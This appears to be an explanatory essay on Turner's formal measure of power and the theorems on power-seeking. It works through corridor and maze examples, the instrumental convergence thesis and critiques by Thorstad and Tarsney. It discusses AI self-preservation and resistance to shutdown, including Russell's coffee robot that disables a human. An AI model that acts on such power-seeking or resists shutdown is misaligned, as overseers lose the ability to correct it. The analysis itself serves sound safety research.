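# Formal power as average achievable value, and what power-seeking theorems show about capable systems

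## The question and the concepts it needs

Formal power measures how much an agent could achieve from a given situation, averaged over many goals the agent might have. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. Alexander Turner defined the measure in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (2019) for research on the risks of artificial intelligence. Since at least 2008, researchers in that field had argued that an advanced system would try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, almost whatever its designers had asked it to do. Turner and several co-authors later proved theorems about how often, across many goals, the best course of action keeps options open.

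Writers on AI safety now cite those theorems as showing that a system that can achieve many goals will probably seek power. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which tests language models by having them administer a Linux computer, cites Turner's work for the view that "sufficiently capable goal-directed systems will naturally seek power". *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, relies on the same work in a section headed "Why Capable Systems Develop Self-Preservation Goals".

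The wording in *Institutional AI* shifts during its argument. The heading is about capable systems. The text under it is about capable goal-seeking systems, which are a smaller class, and the theorem it cites is about optimal policies, which are mathematical objects that do as well as possible at one particular goal. A reader can easily miss these shifts, partly because formal power resembles some definitions of intelligence, which also average an agent's success over many goals. The question is which conclusions hold for any system with broad ability, and which require a system that pursues a goal, perhaps optimally.

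### A fork in a corridor

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard way of modelling choices made one after another. A very small one will do to introduce the parts. A robot stands at a fork in a corridor. To the left is a bay where the robot switches off for good. To the right is a doorway into a room with a desk, a window and a bench. Once inside, the robot can stay at any of these three places or move between them, but it cannot go back to the corridor. (This is a cut-down relative of an example in Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which has a shutdown state and two rooms.)

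The model has six states: fork, off, doorway, desk, window and bench. The robot's available actions depend on its state. It can go left or right at the fork, but it can only remain off in the off state. A state that an agent cannot leave is a terminal state, and researchers often represent shutdown this way. In this corridor, each action in a given state always has the same result, but the general model allows chance. If the floor were wet, "right" might take the robot to the doorway nine times in ten and leave it at the fork otherwise. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the robot reached that state.

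A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. "Go right, then to the desk, then stay there" is an incomplete policy, because a complete one also specifies what the robot would do at the window and the bench, even if it never gets there. If no actions are chosen by chance, this corridor has 162 complete policies, since the robot has two options at the fork, three at the doorway, and three at each of the three places in the room.

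In this literature, a reward function represents the robot's goal by assigning a number to each state. For example, a reward function with 1 at the desk and 0 everywhere else represents the goal of being at the desk. At every time step, the robot receives the number for its current state as a reward. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. Turner calls an agent farsighted when γ is close to 1, which is what the word means in the title of the 2019 paper.

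The value of a policy π from a state is the expected sum of all these discounted rewards:

V(π) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the state one step later, and R gives the reward for each. The optimal value of the state is the largest value that any policy achieves from it, and a policy that achieves it from every state is optimal for that reward function. Take the desk goal with γ at 0.9. A robot that goes straight to the desk arrives after two steps and collects 1 at every step from then on, which comes to 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. If it stops for one step at the window on the way, it gets 7.29. If it turns left, it gets nothing. The optimal value of the fork is therefore 8.1.

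Other goals give other answers.

| Reward function | γ | Value of going left | Best value of going right | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the desk, 0 elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | right |
| 1 when off, 0 elsewhere | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | left |
| 1 at the desk, 0.6 when off, 0 elsewhere | 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.1 | right |
| 1 at the desk, 0.6 when off, 0 elsewhere | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | left |

So optimality alone does not make a robot avoid shutdown. For some reward functions, the optimal policy is to go to the bay. In the last two rows, the goal is the same, but the discount rate determines whether the robot goes to the bay, because the bay is one step nearer than the desk.

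The goal enters the calculation of optimal value only through the reward numbers. Along the route to the desk, the discounted number of visits is 1 for the fork, 0.9 for the doorway and 8.1 for the desk, whatever the goal is. The reward function sets the number by which each count is multiplied. A researcher can therefore keep the corridor fixed and change the goal, as Turner's papers do. Formal power is the average of the resulting optimal values, after some rescaling. Optimal value does not describe any agent's behaviour. The fork has an optimal value of 8.1 for the desk goal even if the robot's program picks its moves by tossing a coin.

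Calling a reward function a goal is also imprecise. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which reward is a signal that adjusts a system during training. The trained system may not have reward as its aim. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) concedes in a footnote that it uses the term "somewhat loosely" to refer to a trained agent's goals. This imprecision does not affect the mathematics, but it matters when someone applies the mathematics to a real system.

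### What is useful and what agents will do

The informal argument behind the theorems is older than they are. Most later writers cite the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called it the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something an agent wants as a means, and a final goal is something it wants for its own sake. The thesis is that certain instrumental values are convergent, meaning that attaining them would make an agent's goal more likely to come about "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

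The claim before the word "implying" is about usefulness, and the claim after it, which is about behaviour, does not follow from it. An agent can find a means useful for nearly everything it wants and still forgo it because of something else it wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and notes that many later authors state only the first and then argue as though they had the second. Money, for example, would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

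The two claims are even easier to distinguish in the corridor. The map shows that the doorway is useful for reaching the desk, but whether this robot will go through it depends on its program.

Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent, meaning one with more "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons and act on them. This is sensible, but it assumes the agent already has a final goal. The orthogonality thesis, from the same paper, holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so we cannot infer an agent's goal from its intelligence. Bostrom also hedges the instrumental convergence thesis more than people who cite it tend to. An agent without easy ways to gather resources may not find them worth the effort, competition with equally powerful agents complicates the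 picture, and an agent's specific actions can be hard to predict even when its instrumental reasons are convergent.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis than Thorstad is, and spells out its assumptions. We can predict some of an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final goals, provided that the agent is at least minimally rational about means and ends. For Tarsney, an artificial agent is roughly a system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Tarsney thinks it far from obvious that every system with sufficient cognitive capabilities must be an agent of this kind, but likely that people will choose to build such agents, because a system that can carry out a complex plan unaided is worth a lot of money. If that is right, the prediction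 may come true of many capable systems, but partly for economic reasons, which a theorem about ability would not have shown.

### Ability without pursuit

A taxi driver waiting at a rank knows the streets well enough to reach any address in the city. A stranger could test this by naming addresses and timing the trips. She has broad ability, meaning that she can achieve many different goals if someone directs her to them, but she isn't pursuing any of those goals while she waits. She begins goal pursuit when a passenger names an address and she starts choosing turns because they lead there.

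A full tank is useful for reaching almost any address in the city, whether the taxi is parked or moving. Saying that the driver will stop for petrol is different, because it is a prediction about what someone with a journey to make will do. It is a poor prediction if the journey is short or the passenger is late for a train.

The example makes the inference look a little stronger than it is, because a taxi driver has aims of her own even when the taxi is empty. She wants to earn a living, so she probably will fill the tank between fares. Nearly every capable creature we meet has aims of its own, which may be why we so easily confuse being able to reach goals with pursuing them. The navigation device on her dashboard shows the difference more clearly, since it can produce a route to any address in the city but nobody expects it to try to get petrol.

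People build capable systems in order to direct them at tasks, and a system with a task is pursuing something. This gives some force to the objection that the distinction has little practical use. But the prediction then depends on the task, how the system goes about it and what else restrains it, and someone has to find those things out. In the paper that cites Turner, Azarm and colleagues draw a related distinction between a system's capabilities, meaning what it can accomplish, and its propensities, meaning what it is inclined to do in a given setting. They built their test to measure propensities.

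### The quarrel over anthropomorphism

Turner wanted a formal definition because of a dispute over whether fears of power-seeking machines merely project human drives onto them. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that people fear a takeover because intelligence was tied to dominance in our evolutionary history as primates. In their view, intelligence helps achieve goals but does not supply them, and it no more produces a drive to dominate "than horns do". They also argued that AI systems had no need to develop a survival instinct because they did not evolve.

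Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has written at length about AI risk, answered with a Markov decision process, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy presses the button. Russell's point was that the reward for coffee is enough to produce this behavior, without hatred or a built-in survival instinct.

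LeCun replied that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that the robot's reason to preserve itself ends once the coffee has arrived. Zador asked why anyone should think switching off the human was the best solution, given that humans might retaliate. Russell answered that it was the best solution in the process he had defined.

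Russell, LeCun and Zador were partly arguing about different things. All three could accept that intelligence does not supply goals, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Russell was describing the optimal policy for one reward function in one environment. LeCun was describing the reward functions that sensible people would choose, and Zador doubted that the environment was realistic. A single example cannot show how common such cases are among the goals an agent might have. To find that out, we need a defined set of goals and a way to measure power across them.

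The Turner preprint, from the same year, cites this debate and the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that "thinking does not imply subjugating". It openly sides against the sceptics. It covers only deterministic environments, and it draws the reward for each state independently from the same distribution.

The 2021 version of the work added four authors (Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli) and appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Its tone was cooler, with Turner and colleagues offering to "clarify this discussion". They also replaced the assumption of independent rewards with comparisons between reward functions that assign the same rewards but to different states. In their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal, because the real world is not fully observable and trained agents may fall far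 short of the best possible reward. They replaced it with a condition on how an agent's choices change when its inputs change.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), arranges the papers in order, from optimal policies to learned ones, and explains why the work began with optimality. It treats optimal policies as "a reasonable formalization" of highly intelligent agents. The choice is understandable, since no policy can achieve a goal better than an optimal one. But an optimal policy is optimal for one reward function, which all its actions serve, so modeling intelligence this way assumes from the start that an intelligent system pursues a goal.

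## Computing the formal power of a state

Turner and colleagues calculate formal power for one state at a time, using the dynamics (the Markov decision process without a reward function), a discount rate and a reward distribution (a probability distribution over reward functions). The simplest reward distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from the numbers between 0 and 1. The examples here all use this distribution, but a different one can change which states are powerful.

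### The procedure

Here is the calculation for the robot at the fork in the corridor.

1. Fix the dynamics and the discount rate. The corridor stays as it was, and γ is 0.9.
2. Draw a reward function. Suppose the draw gives 0.5 to the fork, 0.7 to the off state, 0.2 to the doorway, 0.4 to the desk, 0.9 to the window and 0.3 to the bench.
3. Solve for the optimal value of the fork. Going left is worth 0.5 + 6.3 = 6.8. Going right and settling at the window is worth 0.5 + 0.18 + 7.29 = 7.97, and no other policy does better.
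4. Subtract the reward of the current state, which leaves 7.47.
5. Multiply by (1−γ)/γ, which is 1/9 here. The result is 0.83.
6. Repeat with new draws and average. For the fork, the average comes to about 0.78.

As a formula:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where V*(s) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R.

The third step takes the most work. In a world too large to solve by inspection, a program can use value iteration, which starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the state's reward plus γ times the value of the best available next step, until the values settle. The program has to repeat this for every draw, so the method is practical only for small worlds and can't be used to calculate the formal power of a company or a government.

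The measure is informative only because the agent picks its policy after the goal is drawn. If the robot had to commit to a route before learning its goal, every route would average exactly 1/2, because every state has an average reward of 1/2. The fork scores 0.78 because the robot can go to the bay under some goals and to the window under others.

### Why subtract, and why multiply

Formal power subtracts the reward of the starting state because the agent did nothing to earn it. Suppose that every reward function in some distribution gave 10 to the fork and at most 1 to every other state. Without the subtraction, the fork would seem powerful, even though the robot must leave it at once and can never return. With independent uniform rewards, the starting reward adds an average of 1/2 to every state, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it obscures the differences between them when the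 agent is short-sighted. As γ approaches 0, optimal value shrinks to the reward of the current state, which averages 1/2 no matter what the agent can do next.

The multiplier, (1−γ)/γ, adjusts for the length of the future. An agent's discounted number of steps, counting the present one, is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Average optimal value therefore tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Without the present step, the discounted steps add up to γ/(1−γ), and the multiplier rescales that total to 1. Formal power is thus a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards themselves. In the draw above, the doorway gets a weight of 0.1 and the window a weight of 0.9, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 is again 0.83.

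Turner and colleagues also prove that formal power changes continuously with γ. This lets them define it at γ = 0, where only the next step matters, and at γ = 1, where only the long run matters.

### Worked values

The example in the 2021 paper contains three states that differ in what the agent can do next. The first is terminal. From the second, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. From the third, it can also stay or move to a neighbour, but from there it must return immediately.

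In the terminal state, the agent receives the same reward R at every future step. The weights add up to 1, so the normalised value is R, and the average of R is 1/2.

When the agent can choose freely between two places to stay, it goes to the better one and stays there. Its normalised value is the larger of two independent draws, which averages 2/3.

If the neighbour sends the agent back home, the agent can visit it at most every other step. When the neighbour has the higher reward, the best policy is to visit it at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and spend the even-numbered steps at home. When home has the higher reward, the best policy is to stay there. In both cases, the agent gets the higher of the two rewards on odd steps and the home reward on even steps. Across all reward functions, the higher reward averages 2/3 and the home reward averages 1/2. The odd steps have a combined weight of 1/(1+γ)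 and the even steps γ/(1+γ), so the power of the state is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

| State | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | Formal power, γ = 0.9 | Formal power, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Can stay, or visit a neighbour that sends it back | 5.79 | 58.3 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Can stay in either of two places | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

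Suppose an agent can reach any of n places in one step and stay there, and each place's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent's formal power is then the average of the best of the n draws. The best draw is below a number x only if all n draws are, which has probability xⁿ. Its average is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n+1), or n/(n+1). One place gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4, and 99 give 0.99. Each extra place adds less than the one before, because it helps only when its value beats all the others.

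In the corridor, the doorway, desk, window and bench each have a power of 3/4, and the off state has 1/2. To compute the fork's power, let y be the normalised value of going right under a given draw. The bay's reward is an independent uniform draw, so the larger of y and that reward averages (1 + y²)/2. When γ is 0.9, y² averages 0.557 over all draws, so the fork's power is (1 + 0.557)/2, or about 0.78.

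So the robot loses power whichever way it turns, because each turn closes off some options. Going right reduces its power from 0.78 to 0.75, and going left reduces it to 0.5. Turner and colleagues therefore define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much power. By this definition, going right seeks more power than going left.

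A robot that is switched off for good still has half the maximum score, because some reward functions rate the off state highly and the robot satisfies those perfectly by doing nothing. With this distribution, 1/2 is the minimum score, since any fixed routine earns that much on average. The amount by which a score exceeds 1/2 is a better guide to the agent's control than the score itself.

### Two bounds

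At best, an agent collects the highest reward in the world at every step, so formal power cannot exceed the average, over draws, of the highest reward in any state. A state reaches this ceiling if the agent can move from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay in any state. With six states and uniform rewards, the ceiling is 6/7, or about 0.86. The fork's power is below this ceiling at every γ. Even at γ = 1 it is only 4/5, because the robot can end up in any of four states but cannot stay at the fork or the doorway.

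The other bound applies when an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step. Turner and colleagues prove that if all rewards lie between b and c, the powers of the two states differ by at most (c − b)(1−γ). This is because an agent in the worse state can always step across to the better one. That step has a weight of 1−γ, and the most the agent can lose on it is the whole range of rewards, c − b. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

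For a farsighted agent, power can differ greatly between neighbouring states only if the agent cannot reliably undo the move between them in one step. Entering the bay in the corridor is such a move. A wrong turn that the robot could reverse a moment later would barely change its power.

### Power as a disposition

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues adopt what they call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. A disposition is something a thing has whether or not it ever shows, so on this view a person with money has power before spending any of it, and someone under physical restraint has little power even if they want nothing beyond their reach. Optimal value represents the ability to achieve one goal, so averaging it over the reward distribution represents the ability to achieve a range of goals.

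*power and luck* (2012), a critique of rational-choice accounts of power, discusses a related definition by the political theorist Brian Barry. Barry understood power as a person's "ability to change outcomes" from what they would otherwise have been, in the direction the person desires. The comparison with what would have happened anyway separates power from luck. A robot that is permanently off, and whose goal is to be off, fully achieves its goal, but through luck rather than power. Formal power handles such cases by averaging over goals, since the same robot does badly under most others. Subtracting the reward of the current state also removes the luck of starting somewhere pleasant. Unlike Barry's definition, formal power does not depend on what the agent wants, or on whether it has a goal at all.

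Formal power is also a property of a situation and leaves out the skill of the agent in it. A reader of Edouard Harris's work on formal power objected that our options only narrow as we age, so a baby would have more power than an adult. Harris agreed with the reasoning and suggested testing it by sending an agent to an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns. The calculation credits the baby with an optimal policy for every goal, so it leaves out much of an adult's advantage, which is knowing how to get things done. A measure for imperfect agents has to account for that knowledge.

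### Mazes

Harris reports in *Summary of the sequence* that Gladstone AI, a company Harris co-founded, computed formal power on small grids. The agent occupies one cell and can stay put or step up, down, left or right if nothing blocks the way. Each cell's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and value iteration finds the optimal policy for each draw of rewards.

On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more power than the corner because an agent in the corner may need four steps to reach the best cell, while one at the centre never needs more than two. The rule for free choices gives the power of each cell when γ is near 0 or 1. When γ is close to 0, only the next step matters, so a corner, with three available cells, has a power of about 3/4, the middle of an edge about 4/5, and the centre about 5/6. As γ approaches 1, the delay stops mattering, and the power of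 all nine cells approaches 9/10.

Harris then computed power in a maze. With γ at 0.01, power was highest at the junctions, lower along the corridors and lowest at the dead ends, as expected from the number of cells the agent can occupy next. Counting its current cell, the agent has two options at a dead end, three in a corridor and four at a three-way junction, which give powers of about 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Power was roughly the same at every junction, regardless of its position in the maze.

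With γ at 0.99, the high values clustered around a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of exits. The agent needs at least ten steps to reach the bottom right from the first, but can reach any cell within seven steps from the second. The short-sighted agent had about equal power at both, while the farsighted agent had more at the second. An irregular grid of 220 cells showed the same pattern, with power highest at local junctions when γ was 0.1 and at central cells when γ was 0.99.

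Harris describes this as power concentrating in fewer states as the planning horizon grows, and thinks it at least hints that farsighted agents might come to compete over those states, but warns that experiments with a single agent cannot settle the matter. The animation that runs through the discount rates can exaggerate the concentration, because the colours in each frame run from the lowest power in that frame to the highest, so a tiny difference can look stark. Every move in these grids appears to be reversible, in which case the power of neighbouring cells cannot differ by more than 0.01 when γ is 0.99. The central cells are the best places for a farsighted agent to wait, but only by a small margin, which disappears as γ approaches 1.

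An agent's power does not always rise with its planning horizon, although Harris says it does. It does rise in a grid where the agent can stay in any cell. But in the 2021 example, the power of the state whose neighbour sends the agent back falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1, because a farsighted agent also cares about the steps it must spend back in that state.

### Empowerment

Formal power has an older relative that does without goals altogether. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's empowerment as the channel capacity between its actions and what its sensors register at a later time. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it measures how much information a line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message and its later observations are what arrives. In symbols, the empowerment of a state s over n steps is

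E(s) = maximum over p of I(A; Sₙ)

where A is a sequence of n actions, Sₙ is what the agent observes n steps later, p is a probability distribution over action sequences, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A would reveal about Sₙ.

In a world without chance, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of distinct observations the agent could bring about. Starting from the fork, the robot in the corridor can be in either of two states after one step and any of four after two. If it can observe its own position, the fork therefore has an empowerment of 1 bit over one step and 2 bits over two. The off state has 0 bits. Like formal power, empowerment measures potential. Salge and colleagues point out that the distribution p used in the calculation need not describe how the agent actually behaves.

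Formal power and empowerment often agree. If an agent can go to any of n places and stay there, formal power with uniform rewards is n/(n+1) and empowerment is log₂ n, so both rise with n. Turner and colleagues draw three small environments where the measures differ. In one of them, empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. A simple case of this kind is a hall with two side rooms, where the agent must change places at every step. After an odd number of steps from the hall, the agent can be in either room, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it must be back in the hall, so empowerment is 0 bits. As the agent looks further ahead, the hall's empowerment keeps alternating between these values, while its formal power converges to 7/12.

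The remaining two environments have the same empowerment but different formal power. In both, a traveller takes one of two trains and then stays for good in one of two hotels. In the first version, each train goes to a different hotel, and in the second, either train can go to either hotel. Empowerment is 1 bit in both versions at every horizon, because there are always two places where the traveller could be. But a traveller who likes the slow train and the seaside hotel can be sure of having both only in the second version. With γ at 0.5, formal power is about 0.62 in the first version and 0.67 in the second.

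These objections apply to the original definition, and Turner and colleagues accept that an adjusted one might avoid them. Later papers have adjusted it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed number of steps with a random stopping time governed by the discount rate, so the result no longer depends on whether the horizon is odd or even. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures the agent's influence over its whole path, not only the end. On this version, the traveller with a free choice of hotel has 2 bits and the other traveller has 1.

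None of these repairs connects empowerment to goals. Ji and colleagues prove that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a reward function the agent does not yet know, provided that the reward distribution favours no direction over another. Otherwise, a state can have high empowerment and allow no adaptation at all. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of goal attainment, built from the probability that a person would reach each of a set of goals if they were pursuing it. They show that empowerment can be large while attainment is zero. A machine that chose an interface to maximise a person's empowerment could pick one with endless settings that nobody cares about over one that lets the person reach every goal they might have.

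Formal power can avoid this mistake only if the reward distribution reflects what matters. Suppose there are ten light switches beside the robot's desk, and the robot can choose any setting of them in one step. If each of the 1,024 settings counts as a separate state with its own independent reward, the formal power of the desk rises from 3/4 to more than 0.999. If the distribution gives every setting the same reward, the power stays at 3/4.

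## Choosing which goals to average over

We have calculated almost every power value so far by assuming that each state's reward is an independent uniform draw. Suppose instead that we know for certain that the robot's goal gives a reward of 1 for being off and 0 for everything else. The off state then has a power of 1, since the robot collects the highest reward at every future step. The fork also has a power of 1, because the robot can go straight to the bay, while the desk, window and bench have a power of 0. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution of this kind gives the greatest possible power to a state the agent can never leave.

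In a less extreme case, there is a probability q that the goal is to be off and a probability 1 − q that it is to be at the desk. The off state then has a power of q and the desk a power of 1 − q, so the off state has more power whenever q is above one half. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing states across every way of reassigning the same rewards among them, which gives theorems about most goals. But calculating the power of a particular state still requires specifying how likely each goal is.

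### States, features and histories

Drawing each state's reward independently assumes that an agent might care about any state separately from the others. The choice of distribution affects how much states differ in power more than it affects which states have more. Suppose each state has a reward of 1 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The off state then has a power of 0.01, and the desk, from which the robot can settle in any of three places, has about 0.03. If the probability is 99/100 instead, the figures are 0.99 and 0.999999. The desk has more power in both cases, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of three to about one per cent. The results of Turner and colleagues imply that the desk never has less power than the off state as long as all rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution.

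But people who design reward functions rarely give each state its own number. A video game might award points for eating a dot, regardless of where the dot is or what else is on the screen. Such a reward depends on a few features of the state, and the choice of features can erase, widen or reverse the desk's lead.

- Suppose the only feature is whether the robot is on or off, with one uniform draw for each. The off state and the desk both have a power of 1/2. The robot can still choose among three places in the room, but they all have the same reward, so the choice is worth nothing.
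- Suppose the features are light, which the window and the bench have, and a work surface, which the desk has. The bay has neither. If each feature's reward is a uniform draw between 0 and 1, the desk has a power of 2/3 and the off state has 0.
- Now let the draws lie between −1 and 0, so that the robot dislikes both light and work. The desk's power is −1/3 and the off state's is still 0, and every goal in the distribution favours shutdown.

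A goal can also concern a sequence of events, such as visiting the desk, the window and the bench in that order. Suppose each goal assigns an independent value, uniform between 0 and 1, to every sequence of places the robot could occupy over the next three steps. A robot that is off has one possible sequence, whose value averages 1/2. A robot at the desk has 27, and the best of 27 values averages 27/28, or about 0.96. Each further step triples the number of sequences for the robot at the desk but adds none for the robot that is off, so staying on has a larger advantage under these goals than under goals about single states.

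The difference disappears if the goals also cover the robot's actions. Suppose the robot's controller sends one of three commands at every step, even when the robot is off and the commands do nothing. If goals can distinguish histories by their commands, the robot in the bay also has 27 histories, and both states score 0.96. Then no first move is better than another on average, and the best behaviour for a randomly chosen goal would look like twitching. The tie depends on counting commands that have no other effect. Goals based only on security camera footage would not produce the tie, because commands sent while the robot is off don't change the footage.

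| What the goals are about | Off state | Desk |
|---|---|---|
| Being off, and nothing else | 1 | 0 |
| Each state separately, uniform rewards | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Being on or off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Light and a work surface, both liked | 0 | 0.67 |
| Light and a work surface, both disliked | 0 | −0.33 |
| The sequence of places over three steps | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| The sequence of places and commands over three steps | 0.96 | 0.96 |

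Every row uses the same corridor. Rewards over features are probably closest to what designers write down, but they give three different results here, depending on which features the designer picks and whether the agent is rewarded for them.

### How many states is shutdown?

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes a critic who imagines a student writing up every action on a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, and all states have equal power. A related objection is that a single terminal state might be a million states that look alike to us, in which case most goals would favour going there.

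Turner once found this convincing but came to think it was wrong. The person training an agent decides what it receives as input and which actions it can take, and the task determines how those actions affect later inputs. Together, these fix the states. Saying that the "game over" screen in Pac-Man is really 5 googolplex different states would be a false claim about how the program encodes the game.

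That is a good answer for a system that already exists. It helps less with forecasts about future systems, because we do not know what their inputs will be. It also leaves open which of the available distinctions will matter to an agent's goals. For example, the robot's inputs might register the ten light switches beside its desk even if none of its goals depend on them.

Thorstad uses a similar idea to challenge the argument that most agents would avoid shutdown. The "Dreamland" example replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step, but it can never leave the network. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the agent can also stay in any state, a Dreamland of 99 states has a power of 99/100 with uniform rewards, compared with 1/2 for the single shutdown state. In the corridor, a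 very farsighted robot cares only about the best place to settle. With one bay and three places in the room, it goes to the bay for a quarter of uniform goals. If Dreamland replaces the bay, it goes there for 99 out of 102, or 97%.

Thorstad considers two replies. Defenders of the theorems could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then the danger is easy to fix, since we could teach artificial agents about Dreamland and let them enter it. Or defenders could say that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states of Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If an agent would treat 99 connected states much as it treats one, we can't infer much from the fact that a model represents shutdown as a single state.

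Defenders of the second reply could keep some of the counting by including only the differences that goals are likely to track. They could say that real goals distinguish the desk from the window more often than they distinguish one sheep from the next. If all 99 states share a single reward, Dreamland's power falls back to 1/2 while the desk's stays at 3/4. This seems reasonable, but it is a claim about the goals of real systems, so it needs evidence about those systems, which a map of the environment can't provide.

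### Ranking situations without choosing a distribution

Tarsney asks what would hold for every distribution that expresses ignorance about an agent's goals, rather than picking a single distribution. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, where each branch is settled either by its choice or by chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. A utility function represents its goal by giving each outcome a number between 0 and 1. The framework has no intermediate rewards or discount rate, so it covers many goals that the Markov models leave out. But it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so its results apply only to systems that pursue a goal.

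Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- The distribution is symmetric, meaning that any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as the same utilities handed to different outcomes.
- It is regular, which means roughly that it rules nothing out. Every set of utility functions with some volume has some probability.
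- It is almost surely non-uniform. The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero, since such an agent would in effect have no goal.

Independent uniform utilities meet all three. A distribution that rewards only shutdown is neither symmetric nor regular.

Suppose a random agent must choose between branches A and B of the tree, and some ranking puts A above B. The ranking is weakly instrumentally convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose A, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses A with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

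Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of probabilities for the outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow in a branch yields one lottery. There are four ways to define when A's range is wider than B's.

| Ranking | A has more power than B if | A random agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others | more often than B (strict) |
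| Interiority | B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range | with probability 1 (absolute) |
| Permuted inclusion | B's lotteries, after someone relabels the outcomes, are among A's, and A has others | at least as often as B (weak) |
| Permuted interiority | B's lotteries, after relabelling, lie strictly inside A's range | more often than B (strict) |

Suppose the options after A include those after B: A leads to a choice of desk or window, and B leads only to the desk. A robot that prefers the window takes A. One that prefers the desk can reach it either way, so it tosses a coin. If we exclude ties and weight the two preferences equally, the robot takes A three times in four.

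Interiority is a stronger condition, which requires B's best lottery to lie strictly inside A's range. With A, the agent can then shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one and still be within that range. For example, any agent that isn't indifferent among three outcomes would rather choose one freely than have a machine pick one at random. Such an agent would even accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get A rather than B.

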